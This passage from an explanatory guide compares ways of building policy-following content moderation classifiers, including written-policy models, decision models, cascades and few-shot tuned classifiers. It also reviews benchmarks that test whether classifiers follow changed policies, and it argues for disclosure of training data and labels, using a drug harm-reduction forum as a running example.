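This method needs policies on which human readers nearly always agree, and the team worked only in English. They also left out rules that depend on facts outside the text or on the writer's intentions. The method suits the forum's ban on offers, because an offer is visible in the post, but not a ban on posts "meant to tempt new users", which depends on the writer's intentions.

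OpenAI took a different approach with Safety Reasoner, the internal model it patterned gpt-oss-safeguard on. Safety Reasoner writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched a human expert's. OpenAI reports that it can now update a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier.

Training a model on policies doesn't guarantee that it uses them. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested DynaGuard-8B, a guard model made for custom policies, by removing the rule that a harmful item broke. The model switched its verdict to safe only 36% of the time.

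### How accurate gpt-oss-safeguard is

The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, 120b and 20b, are named for their approximate number of parameters in billions. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares them with Safety Reasoner, with gpt-5-thinking (a leading general model at the time) and with the gpt-oss models OpenAI made them from.

| Model | All policies right, internal test | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
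|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The first column uses a very strict measure, which helps explain its very low scores. Each model received several policies at once and had to classify every text under all of them. A text counted as correct only if every verdict matched the reference labels. If there were seven policies and each verdict was independently right 90% of the time, all seven would be right 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of the time.

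Seven is only an example, because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If mistakes are again assumed to be independent, a score of 46.3% would mean that 77% of single verdicts were right with three policies, and 96% with twenty. Mistakes probably cluster on the same hard texts, which would make the share lower in each case. A developer therefore can't work out from this score how often a verdict on a single policy will be right.

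The test is more useful for comparing models. Fine-tuning raised the larger gpt-oss model's score by 13.8 points and the smaller one's by 11.5, which are large gains. The smaller safeguard model leads gpt-5-thinking by only 0.4 points, and we can't rule out chance without knowing the size of the test set. The forum might also get better accuracy than the test results, since it could use one policy at a time. According to OpenAI's user guide, each extra policy in the prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

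Results on the public sets were mixed. Both safeguard models beat gpt-5-thinking on the 2022 moderation set, for which OpenAI supplied its own full policies, but scored slightly lower than it on ToxicChat, for which OpenAI supplied a short handwritten prompt. Qwen3Guard's loose mode, which takes no custom policy, has a reported F1 of 82.8 on ToxicChat, higher than the score of any model in the table.

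That fits the first of two limits OpenAI states. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone, so a dedicated classifier may be worth training for complex risks. The second limit is that reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to run the model on all the content on a large platform.

### Verdicts without the written reasoning

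A language model writes one token at a time, and each token needs another pass through the model. A decision model processes the policy and the post in a single pass, and the software then reads off the probabilities of a few set answers, such as "yes" and "no". Because the output is a score, the developer can still set a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error would be.

These models became popular quickly after the company TypeSafe released one called Jev in September 2026. In October, more than one in four AI requests on the cloud company Vercel's router went to decision models, according to Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026).

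Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) presents a decision model in the CoPE family that checks a post against many policies in one pass. When a language model gets several questions together, its answer to one can affect its answer to the next, so Zentropi trained the model to keep its answers independent. The independence is presumably incomplete, because Zentropi still suggests re-running low-confidence verdicts on their own before a sensitive action. Zentropi's software also processes a long policy once and reuses the result for every post.

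Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) gives the company's own figures for price and for "steerability", its measure of how well a model follows a given policy:

| Model | Steerability | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | $2.50 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | $0.01 (after a free allowance) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | $0.03 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.622 | $0.042 |
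| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | $5.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | $0.18 |

Zentropi designed the benchmark and sells one of the models, so the ranking needs outside confirmation. The price differences are easier to trust. If a post has 100 tokens and the policy has 500, a platform with ten million posts a day would need six billion input tokens a day, which would cost $60 with CoPE-B-S1 and $15,000 with GPT-5.4, excluding output tokens. The drug forum, with 1,000 posts a week, would pay less than a cent a week with CoPE-B-S1 and $1.50 with GPT-5.4, so it can afford whichever model is most accurate.

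Speed may matter more than price in live chat. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes PolicyLM-1.7B, a small decision model from the company Musubi that reads the developer's policy and scores each message from 0 to 1 in several categories. Musubi says the model takes under 50 milliseconds per message (Сизов, 2026, *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*). An earlier version takes category names with short rules (Baseten, *PolicyLM-1B*). That format would suit the forum's ban on sales, though perhaps not a policy with a page of exceptions.

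Skipping the written reasoning could make a guard less accurate, and Li and colleagues measured the effect. A reasoning model normally picks a word at each step and takes that word as its next input. Their guard, LPG, feeds its internal state straight back in instead. It does this ten times, four for the user's intent and six for the relevant rules, and then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". Li and colleagues first built a teacher model that wrote out its reasoning in full, then trained LPG to match the teacher's internal state at the point where the verdict begins. Without this matching, accuracy fell by nearly 20 points.

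On DynaBench, a test with custom policies, LPG got 72.2% of verdicts right with its ten hidden steps and 68.1% with none. Full written reasoning scored 0.92 points higher than the hidden steps but took about 4.8 times as long. The hidden steps therefore provided about four of the five points gained from full written reasoning. Across two benchmarks, LPG averaged 748 milliseconds per item, compared with 8,383 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a general model that reasons in writing, and 232 for DynaGuard-4B, which answers directly. Nobody can read LPG's hidden steps, so a moderator can see which rule it cited but not how it reached that decision.

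Reasoning may help even less in other cases. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* model card lists gpt-oss-20b with an F1 of 0.72 at both its low and default reasoning settings. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* describes a guard model that classifies content against a supplied policy. Developers can switch its reasoning on or off to test the difference on their own posts.

### Cascades

A developer can also keep the slow model but send it less content by using a cheap model to screen the content first, as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. This is called a cascade. In some OpenAI products, the slow check runs in the background while the user carries on, so that the company can step in later if it finds a problem. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes a similar change at the delivery company DoorDash, which replaced a costly system that used a language model for every message. Fast internal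 models now handle the obvious cases, and a language model scores the harder ones.

The savings are easy to estimate. If the cheap model passes on a share f of all items, then

cost per item = c_small + f × c_large

recall = r_small × r_large

where r_large is the share of the harmful items reaching the slow model that it flags. Say the cheap model costs a fiftieth as much as the slow one and passes on 10% of items. The cascade then costs 0.02 + 0.10 = 12% of what the slow model would cost alone. If the cheap model catches 95% of harmful items and the slow one catches 90% of those, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 86%. The slow model can clear up false alarms from the first stage, but it can't recover anything that the first stage dropped. This is why OpenAI tunes its first stage to miss little.

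A cascade also makes the policy harder to change. If the forum decides to ban reviews of dealers, the operator adds a line to the policy and the slow model can apply it at once. But if the fast model learned to detect offers, it may never pass the reviews to the slow model. The operator would have to retrain the fast model, which a written policy was supposed to make unnecessary.

In October 2026 ROOST and Musubi published a guide for practitioners on choosing between these arrangements. Ponak and colleagues summarise its four questions about a model: how accurate it is on the developer's own policy, what it costs at the developer's scale, how fast it is, and how easily it adapts when the policy changes. The guide also covers when a single model beats a cascade. As decision models get cheaper, that should happen more often. (Musubi sells moderation tools, so it has an interest in the answer.)

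### Training on labelled examples

The older way to customise a classifier is to train it on labelled examples, and this used to require thousands or even millions of them. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a large language model could be tuned as a classifier with far fewer. The team, mostly at Google, tuned PaLM 62B, a language model with 62 billion parameters, on 10 to 2,000 examples.

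Mozes and colleagues used a form of parameter-efficient tuning, which changes only a tiny part of a model or adds a small part to it. A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers. The researchers put ten extra lists, together called a soft prompt, in front of the input. These lists don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts only their numbers until the model gives the right answers on the labelled examples. Each list has 8,192 numbers, so training sets 81,920 numbers and leaves the model's 62 billion parameters unchanged. One running copy of the model can therefore serve many forums, each with its own soft prompt.

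One of their test sets consists of offensive sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier. BERT, an older and much smaller model, scored an F1 of 0.67 on it after training on 24,000 examples. PaLM matched that with no more than a dozen examples in an ordinary prompt. It reached 0.77 when tuned on 80 examples and 0.91 when tuned on 2,000. Model size mattered a great deal when there were few labels. T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, scored 0.18 with 80 examples, though it caught up at 2,000. Results were weaker on conversations with several turns. On one such set, PaLM scored 0.60 with 80 examples and 0.68 with 2,000.

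The figure of 80 leaves out another 500 labelled examples, which the team used in these tests to choose the best version of each soft prompt during training. A forum that copied the method exactly would therefore need nearly 600, which one person could still label in a few days.

Google later published a version for Gemma, its family of open models. Google's *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma* uses a method called LoRA, which leaves the input alone and adds a small correction to the weights inside the model. For a weight matrix W, the tuned model uses

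W' = W + B × A

Training changes only B and A, which are long and thin. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a width of 8 together hold 65,536. Google's *Agile Classifiers* reports an F1 of 0.80 after training on 200 examples from Ethos.

CoPE is also a LoRA correction, but it differs from an agile classifier in its training data. Each CoPE training example included a policy, so the model learned to apply whatever policy it is given. An agile classifier is trained on examples that have only labels, so it learns a single boundary, and changing that boundary requires new labels and retraining.

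To add the naloxone exception this way, the forum's operator would collect posts that give away naloxone or test strips, label them 0 and retrain. If those were the only training posts containing the word "naloxone", the model might learn that the word itself is safe, so the operator would also need posts from dealers who mention it. Mozes and colleagues also warn that a small set of labels from one person can pass on that person's biases, though they add that a small set is easier to review and correct.

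### Instructions against examples on Bluesky

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026) used real posts to compare written rules with labelled examples. They took 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky: 1,000 chosen at random, 1,000 that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two members of the team judged each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

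With the written rules, each model received a policy of about 3,000 words. With the examples, each model received a prompt containing ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each label, plus ten safe posts. Nobody fine-tuned a model, so the study doesn't test agile classifiers. The table shows results on the random posts.

| Model | Written policy: precision / recall / F1 | Examples: precision / recall / F1 |
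|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.67 / 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.92 / 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.88 / 0.42 |

Bluesky's own service had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.12, for an F1 of 0.22. Fewer than 30 of the random posts (2.7%) broke the policy, so a single post changes recall by about 0.04, and the gap between 0.60 and 0.59 is not meaningful. But the posts that resembled moderated ones included around 350 violations, and Gemini's scores on them were just as close, at 0.83 with the policy and 0.84 with examples. With examples, Gemma and GPT-5.6 caught more violations among the random posts but also raised more false alarms.

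Including labelled examples made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and multiplied the cost by 2.7 for Gemini and by 32 for GPT-5.6, because every request carried dozens of old posts with their images. Fine-tuning would avoid this, since the model would be trained on the examples once and the prompt would no longer need to include them.

The comparison may also be biased towards the written policy. The examples came from Bluesky's moderation service, and the team disagreed with about 16% of that service's labels in their own sample, so the models that learned from examples had partly learned from what the team considered mistakes.

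When Majumdar and colleagues added specific rules and exceptions to a policy that had only defined each label, models flagged roughly half as many random posts, and F1 rose by as much as 25%. These were large general models, which may handle long policies better than gpt-oss-safeguard does, but the result is a reason not to treat 400 to 600 tokens as the maximum length for a policy.

Two specialised guards did badly on the random posts. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own taxonomy and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. Shieldstral, which does accept custom policies, scored 0.13. Its recall was 0.96, but it flagged 34% of the posts, and a higher threshold might have removed some of the false alarms. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built it to screen training data and moderate chatbot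 conversations, so applying a long social media policy is quite different from its intended use.

### Which to choose

A written policy is the better starting point for most developers. It needs no training data, a change takes minutes, and anyone can read the rule. The drug forum's operator, for example, can state the line between advice and sales in a few sentences and will want to add exceptions as they come up. The operator still needs a few hundred labelled posts to check the classifier's verdicts.

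Training on labels makes more sense when the rule is stable, the volume is high and the labels already exist, as they often do on a platform that has employed moderators for years. It also suits categories that people find easier to recognise than to define, such as sarcasm. Mozes and colleagues tuned PaLM to detect sarcasm using 80 labelled comments, and it scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT scored 0.64 with the full training set. A written policy for sarcasm would probably fail CoPE's requirement that readers nearly always agree.

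It is still unclear how many labels a trained classifier needs to outperform a good written policy. OpenAI's figure of "tens of thousands" is an observation for which it published no supporting numbers, and the Bluesky study didn't use its examples for training. A developer with a few thousand labels would have to test both approaches on the same held-out posts to find out which works better.

An operator can also use a written policy to produce labelled examples. A slow model labels a large batch of posts under the policy, and the operator corrects the doubtful labels by hand and trains a small classifier on the result. Chakrabarti and colleagues made CoPE's training labels in much the same way. When the policy changes, the slow model can relabel the batch, and people only have to review the posts whose labels changed.

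## Testing whether a classifier follows a changed policy

A classifier can score well under a policy without using it. Most language models learned in training that selling drugs is harmful, so they will flag a dealer's advertisement whether or not a forum's rules mention drug sales. An operator who tests only under a policy that matches this training can't tell whether the classifier applies the rules or ignores them until they change a rule.

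The direct test is to run the classifier on the same content under the old and new policies and compare the verdicts. The verdict should change on every item that the new policy treats differently, and only on those.

### Four posts under two policies

Suppose the harm-reduction forum tests a classifier with its own policy, which bans sales and nothing else, and with a stricter one that also bans advice on taking drugs and accounts of using them. The classifier ignores both policies and flags anything that mentions drugs. (1 means flag and 0 means pass.)

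| Post | Correct, forum policy | Correct, strict policy | Classifier, both times | Both right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten pressed pills left, message me" | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "Test a bit of the pill before you take any" | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| "Took MDMA on Saturday, felt low until Wednesday" | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| "Can anyone recommend a dentist in Leeds?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The classifier gets 100% of verdicts right under the strict policy and 75%, or six of eight, across both policies. It gets both verdicts right on 50% of the posts, the two of four where the verdict should stay the same. It gets both right on neither of the two posts where the verdict should change.

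A good test therefore reports those two groups separately and uses policies that differ in more than strictness. A classifier that flagged more posts when a policy sounded strict could get all eight verdicts right here without matching any post to a rule. Adding a policy for a licensed cannabis shop, which allows offers but bans medical advice, would reveal that the classifier wasn't applying the rules.

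### Removing and reordering rules

Deleting a rule is the simplest way to change a policy. DynaGuard-8B passed the deletion test only 36% of the time. In the same test, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, correctly switched to "safe" 64% of the time, and 82% when it reasoned in writing first. The 64% may overstate how well Qwen3-4B follows a changed policy. Its F1 was only 26.9% with the full policy, so it probably missed most violations anyway, and a model that always answers "safe" is right whenever the broken rule is deleted. A paired test should therefore require correct verdicts both before and after the change.

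When Li and colleagues removed the whole list of rules, all three models allowed nearly every item. So the models did respond to having a policy, but their verdicts didn't depend closely enough on the particular rule an item broke.

The order of the rules shouldn't matter either, but DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when Li and colleagues shuffled them. Qwen3-4B with written reasoning stayed at about 77%, though its verdicts were consistent across orderings only 89% of the time. Li and colleagues built a rival to DynaGuard, so they had a reason to look for its weaknesses. Any operator can repeat the test without labels by reordering the rules, running last week's posts again and counting the verdicts that change.

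### Unfamiliar rules

DynaGuard looks much better on DynaBench, the benchmark released with it (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, *DynaGuard*, 2025). DynaBench is a test set of 543 dialogues between users and company chatbots, and the classifier has to decide whether the chatbot broke any rule in its policy. The policies contain between 1 and 91 rules, with a median of 10, and none of the rules appears in the training set.

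| Model | Average F1, six safety benchmarks | F1, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 60.7 |

GuardReasoner and WildGuard recognise the usual harms very well but perform very poorly on new rules. Llama Guard 3 was at a disadvantage because each policy had to fit into one extra category called "Policy Violations". Training on more examples of the usual harms doesn't help much. Qwen3-4B's F1 on DynaBench rose from 26.7 to 33.3 after training on ordinary safety data, compared with 75.4 when it was trained on DynaBench's own varied policies instead.

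For each test policy, Hoover and colleagues prepared some dialogues that break it and others that comply. This keeps the policy fixed and varies the content, the reverse of the direct test. A high score shows that a model can apply rules it hasn't seen before, but not that it would change its verdict on the same dialogue if the policy changed. This may explain why DynaGuard leads this table but does badly when someone deletes a rule.

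Some DynaBench items do have policies that conflict with a model's usual judgments. In a group labelled "anti safety", the policy explicitly allows material that other policies might ban, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. The drug forum needs a classifier that can follow this kind of policy, but the overall F1 combines these items with ones that test rules about discounts and customer surveys.

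### The same image under several policies

PolicyShiftBench, from *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the direct test. It pairs 265 images with an average of 7.55 policy prompts each, making 2,000 items. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each type of risk, and the correct verdict is "unsafe" if any of them blocks the image. For example, one policy, for a family-friendly social network, blocks pictures of cannabis and hard drugs, while another, for places where cannabis is legal, allows cannabis but still blocks hard drugs.

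The benchmark's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses only pairs of prompts for which the correct verdict on an image differs. The model gets credit for a pair only if both its verdicts are right. Song and colleagues work out the share of correct pairs for each image and risk type, then average those shares:

PSS = (1 / number of groups) × Σ (correct pairs in group / all pairs in group)

Suppose one policy blocks an image and three allow it. Pairing the blocking policy with each of the other three gives three pairs, and a classifier that gives the wrong verdict under the blocking policy fails all of them.

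| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Tossing a coin for every verdict would give a Policy Shift Score of about 25. GuardReasoner-VL-3B gets 3.2, so it must nearly always give the same answer under both policies. Its F1 is 59.2, but a model that flagged everything would get 66.7, because half the items are violations. Song and colleagues are therefore too generous when they take its F1 as a sign that it can at least detect risky content.

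Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on matched prompts, in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it. Besides the usual training on correct answers, they added a penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

s_block and s_allow are the model's scores for "unsafe" under the two policies. The penalty is zero once s_block exceeds s_allow by the margin m. Without this penalty, the 7B model's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, although it trained on the same pairs.

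PolicyShiftGuard had an advantage on 16 of the benchmark's 28 test policies, because they also appeared in its training data (with different images). On the 12 new policies, the 7B model's Policy Shift Score was 70.4, close to its 73.8 on familiar policies, but the 3B model's score dropped from 79.0 to 50.5.

Even PolicyShiftGuard-7B did poorly on one of the new policies, written for a bank's identity-check page, which should block every image except those showing an identity document or bank card. Privacy policies usually do the opposite. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 15% of the new privacy items right, GPT-5.4 got 51% and Gemini 3 Flash got 92%. These failures probably don't lower the score of 70.4, because a pair needs two policies that disagree and this is the only new privacy policy.

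Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, also kept the images fixed. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of images, each with an unsafe picture and an edited, safer version. Human annotators labelled the images under five policies. The loosest allows everything, and the strictest forbids even a kiss. After Piao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the loosest policy, it classified every image as safe under all five, so it had learned to answer "safe" without using the policy.

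Piao and colleagues conclude that models do well under conventional policies and badly under counterintuitive ones. Their scores are weak evidence for this, because they calculate F1 separately for each policy and F1 depends on the share of unsafe images, which rises from 0% under the loosest policy to 59% under the strictest. GLM-4V-9B, a general model, had an accuracy of zero under the loosest policy, so it flagged every image. Under the strictest, it had the best F1 in the main comparison, 73.4, but flagging every image would have scored about 74.

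### Exceptions and invented concepts

Most written policies contain rules that modify other rules, like the forum's exception for naloxone. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests such rules with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies. The first policy has about 16 rules that apply independently. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules built on invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about topics such as privacy or fraud.

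In one example, a user under pressure from an editor is collecting details about a named person. That pressure triggers an exception, which waives an ordinary rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop until lawyers approve. The classifier has to list every rule the chatbot broke, usually five to seven, and an answer counts as an exact match only if the whole list is right.

| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
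|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, rule by rule | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Exact match, like OpenAI's score for getting several policies right at once, makes a model look worse as the list gets longer. Zhang and colleagues also report how many rules a model wrongly adds or leaves out, relative to all the rules on either the correct list or the model's. If GPT-5.5 added and omitted rules about equally often, it got roughly 0.6 of 16 rules wrong at the first level, 1.0 of 29 at the second and 2.5 of 33 at the third. Its error rate per rule was then just under 4% at the first two levels and about 7.5% at the third. Exceptions apparently gave GPT-5.5 more chances to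 go wrong without making it less reliable on each rule, while the invented concepts did make it less reliable.

When gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had the whole policy in its prompt, exceptions reduced its exact matches to 2.0%. When Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time, with the related rules already gathered, it reached 42.3%. A forum with a long policy should probably split it up the same way, although asking about each rule separately could require dozens of requests per post.

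At the first level, models often matched a keyword without checking who was speaking or whether the statement was a denial. A forum classifier with this weakness would flag a post that quotes a dealer's message to warn others about it. At the second level, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled that exception out. At the third level, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a conditional rule as broken when it should have used that rule to judge another rule.

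SafePyramid keeps each conversation fixed across its three policies, but Zhang and colleagues don't score whether a model's answer changes correctly from one policy to the next. A different language model wrote the policies for each level, so some of the gap between levels could come from differences between those models.

### Missing context

Sometimes the policy is clear but the post doesn't contain enough information to apply it. A photo of pills with the caption "going round Leeds this weekend" could be a warning or an advertisement. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes many such cases among its 2,166 combinations of image and text. It also divides published policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules and labels how the rules relate, for example where one overrides another or has to apply first.

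The benchmark separates four steps that a single verdict would hide. The first four values in the table are F1 scores averaged across the possible answers.

| Task | Best model | Score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules apply | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| How the rules interact | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Whether context is missing | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Verdict once context is supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
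| Verdict right in every context | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4% | 84.2% |

The last row resembles the paired test, except that Lu and colleagues kept the policy fixed and changed the context. The same image might be meant for adults or children, and its purpose might be medical, educational, public safety or none of these. The best model got every version right in about a third of cases.

LLaVAGuard-7B, a guard model for images, had the highest score on rules about visible content, at 83.7, but scored zero on recognising that one rule overrides another. For example, it would be good at finding pills in a photo but bad at applying an exception for warnings.

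Explicitly giving models the relevant rules and the relations between those rules did little to help the models notice missing context. The largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 got 3.8 points worse. A forum could let its classifier answer "not enough information" and send those posts to a moderator, but these results suggest the classifier would often pick the wrong posts.

### Agreements and conflicts between the tests

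Results on all five benchmarks suggest that classifiers are better at recognising harmful content than at applying a particular policy to it. Specialised training can widen this gap. LLaVAGuard-7B scored 4.7 on a test of how rules interact, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, scored 25.6. On SafeEditBench, QwenGuard-7B averaged 32.8 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 48.7.

Training on many different policies works better, but success on one benchmark may not carry over to another. DynaGuard-8B is the clearest example, with an F1 of 73.1 on DynaBench but only 6.5% exact matches on the easiest level of SafePyramid. Exact match is a harsher measure than F1, which explains part of the difference, but FlexGuard, which is the same size, scored 26.7% on that level. PolicyShiftGuard's lead also comes from its developers' own benchmark, although it had the highest overall average when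 they tested it on SafeEditBench and another image benchmark as well.

Results on written reasoning are mixed. It helped Qwen3-4B respond to a deleted rule. It also raised the Policy Shift Score of Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6 to 29.8, though each verdict then took 13 seconds instead of an eighth of a second. On SafePyramid, more reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most with the invented concepts and hardly at all with independent rules. But Lu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from prompting models to reason about missing context, and PolicyShiftGuard-7B's average F1 fell from 72.9 to 64.0 when its training examples included reasoning.

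These findings are compatible if reasoning mainly helps a general model work through rules it hasn't been trained to apply. A guard already trained on changing policies may gain less from reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Who wrote the policies and labels

Only RuleSafe-VL starts from policies that real platforms use.

| Benchmark | Policies | Content | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
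| DynaBench (test set) | Researchers, with advice from industry | Language models, from handwritten outlines | Set by design; human reviewers agreed with 24 of 25 |
| SafePyramid | Language models | Language models | Majority vote of three models; experts agreed with over 90% of a sample |
| PolicyShiftBench | Researchers, as rules a program can run | Images | The program, using features that three models identified; reviewers accepted 95% |
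| SafeEditBench | Five contrasting policies | Images from an earlier benchmark, some edited by AI | Human annotators |
| RuleSafe-VL | Four platforms' published rules | Existing images and text | Experts, with draft labels from models |

A big advantage of synthetic policies is that the correct answer can be unambiguous. In PolicyShiftBench, a program checks whether an image contains something like cannabis and whether the active policy blocks it. But a real organisation's policy may use the phrase "promotes drug use" without defining "promotes", and moderators may rely on past decisions to interpret it. PolicyShiftBench scores could therefore overstate how well a classifier would follow such a policy.

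SafePyramid, by contrast, could understate how well classifiers follow a changed policy. Few forums have 33 rules about invented concepts, or conversations that break seven of them at once. Exact match is also very sensitive to labeling errors. If 1% of the rule labels were wrong, independently of each other, a perfect classifier would match only about 72% of the lists at the third level. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well people do on the same task, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to the models.

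Even RuleSafe-VL departs from its sources. Lu and colleagues left out rules that depend on a user's history, merged similar rules from different platforms, and deliberately made more than half of the cases impossible to decide without further context. Its scores are therefore more useful for finding where models go wrong than for estimating how often they would go wrong on Reddit.

None of the five benchmarks uses a revision that an organisation actually made, with the old and new wording and the posts it affected. An operator can build such a test itself. For the naloxone exception, the forum would classify the same posts under the policy with and without the new line, including offers of naloxone, offers from dealers who mention it, and ordinary posts that the line shouldn't affect. Two moderators should first label the posts under both versions, because if they can't agree on what the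 exception changes, the classifier's decisions won't resolve the disagreement.

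## Disclosing training data, labels and model versions

Suppose the forum runs this test and its classifier flags every offer of free naloxone, with or without the exception. The operator now knows that the exception has no effect, but not why. Perhaps the training data contained no posts about naloxone, or perhaps it contained hundreds, all labelled as drug dealing. The operator can find out only if the classifier's maker discloses the training data and the source of its labels. The maker also needs to disclose which version is running, because the test result may not apply if a different model is in use the next day.

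### What a developer can infer from training data

Some of a classifier's misses are predictable from its training data alone. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the detection of child sexual abuse material. Platforms find known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of verified material, but new images require a classifier. Some makers train one on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, to avoid handling images that are illegal to possess. This combination can miss abuse that doesn't show a face or explicit nudity. A safety team could plan for those misses if it knew which method its vendor used, but François and colleagues write that teams typically can't find out.

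For the drug forum, it would be most useful to know whether the training data includes harm-reduction posts and whose rules the labellers applied to them. If all the examples came from platforms that ban talk of recreational use, the classifier probably learned to treat safety advice as a violation.

A list of supported languages is weaker evidence than test results for each language, so a developer should ask for those results. Perspective API covers 18 languages, but *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 test in which the API scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

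Training data can also show how a maker tried to fix a weakness. To reduce bias in its moderation model, OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". It labeled a sentence hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was a random object, such as a "black blanket". Adding 69,000 of these examples raised an earlier model's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. The examples should teach a model that the word "black" isn't enough to make a sentence hateful. But in the templates OpenAI describes, every sentence about a group is labeled hateful, so a developer would also want to test harmless sentences about groups.

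Public training data also lets outsiders check whether a model was trained on a test set. Hu could set aside the benchmarks that overlapped with WildGuard's and Aegis's training data because both datasets are open.

### Whose judgement the labels carry

A label records someone's judgement under particular instructions, which may differ from the published definition. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that annotators could apply the label even if a comment met only one of these two conditions. On the drug forum, a regular might swear at a friend who took a second pill too soon. An annotator could have labelled that comment toxic because it is rude, even though it drives nobody away and so doesn't meet the public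 definition.

Jigsaw didn't document who labeled the training data for Perspective API or how they worked. Outsiders have found that the API gives African-American English toxicity scores that are too high, but they can't tell whether this comes from the choice of annotators, their instructions or the comments they labeled. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, new instructions wouldn't help much if the training comments contained hardly any harmless examples of the dialect.

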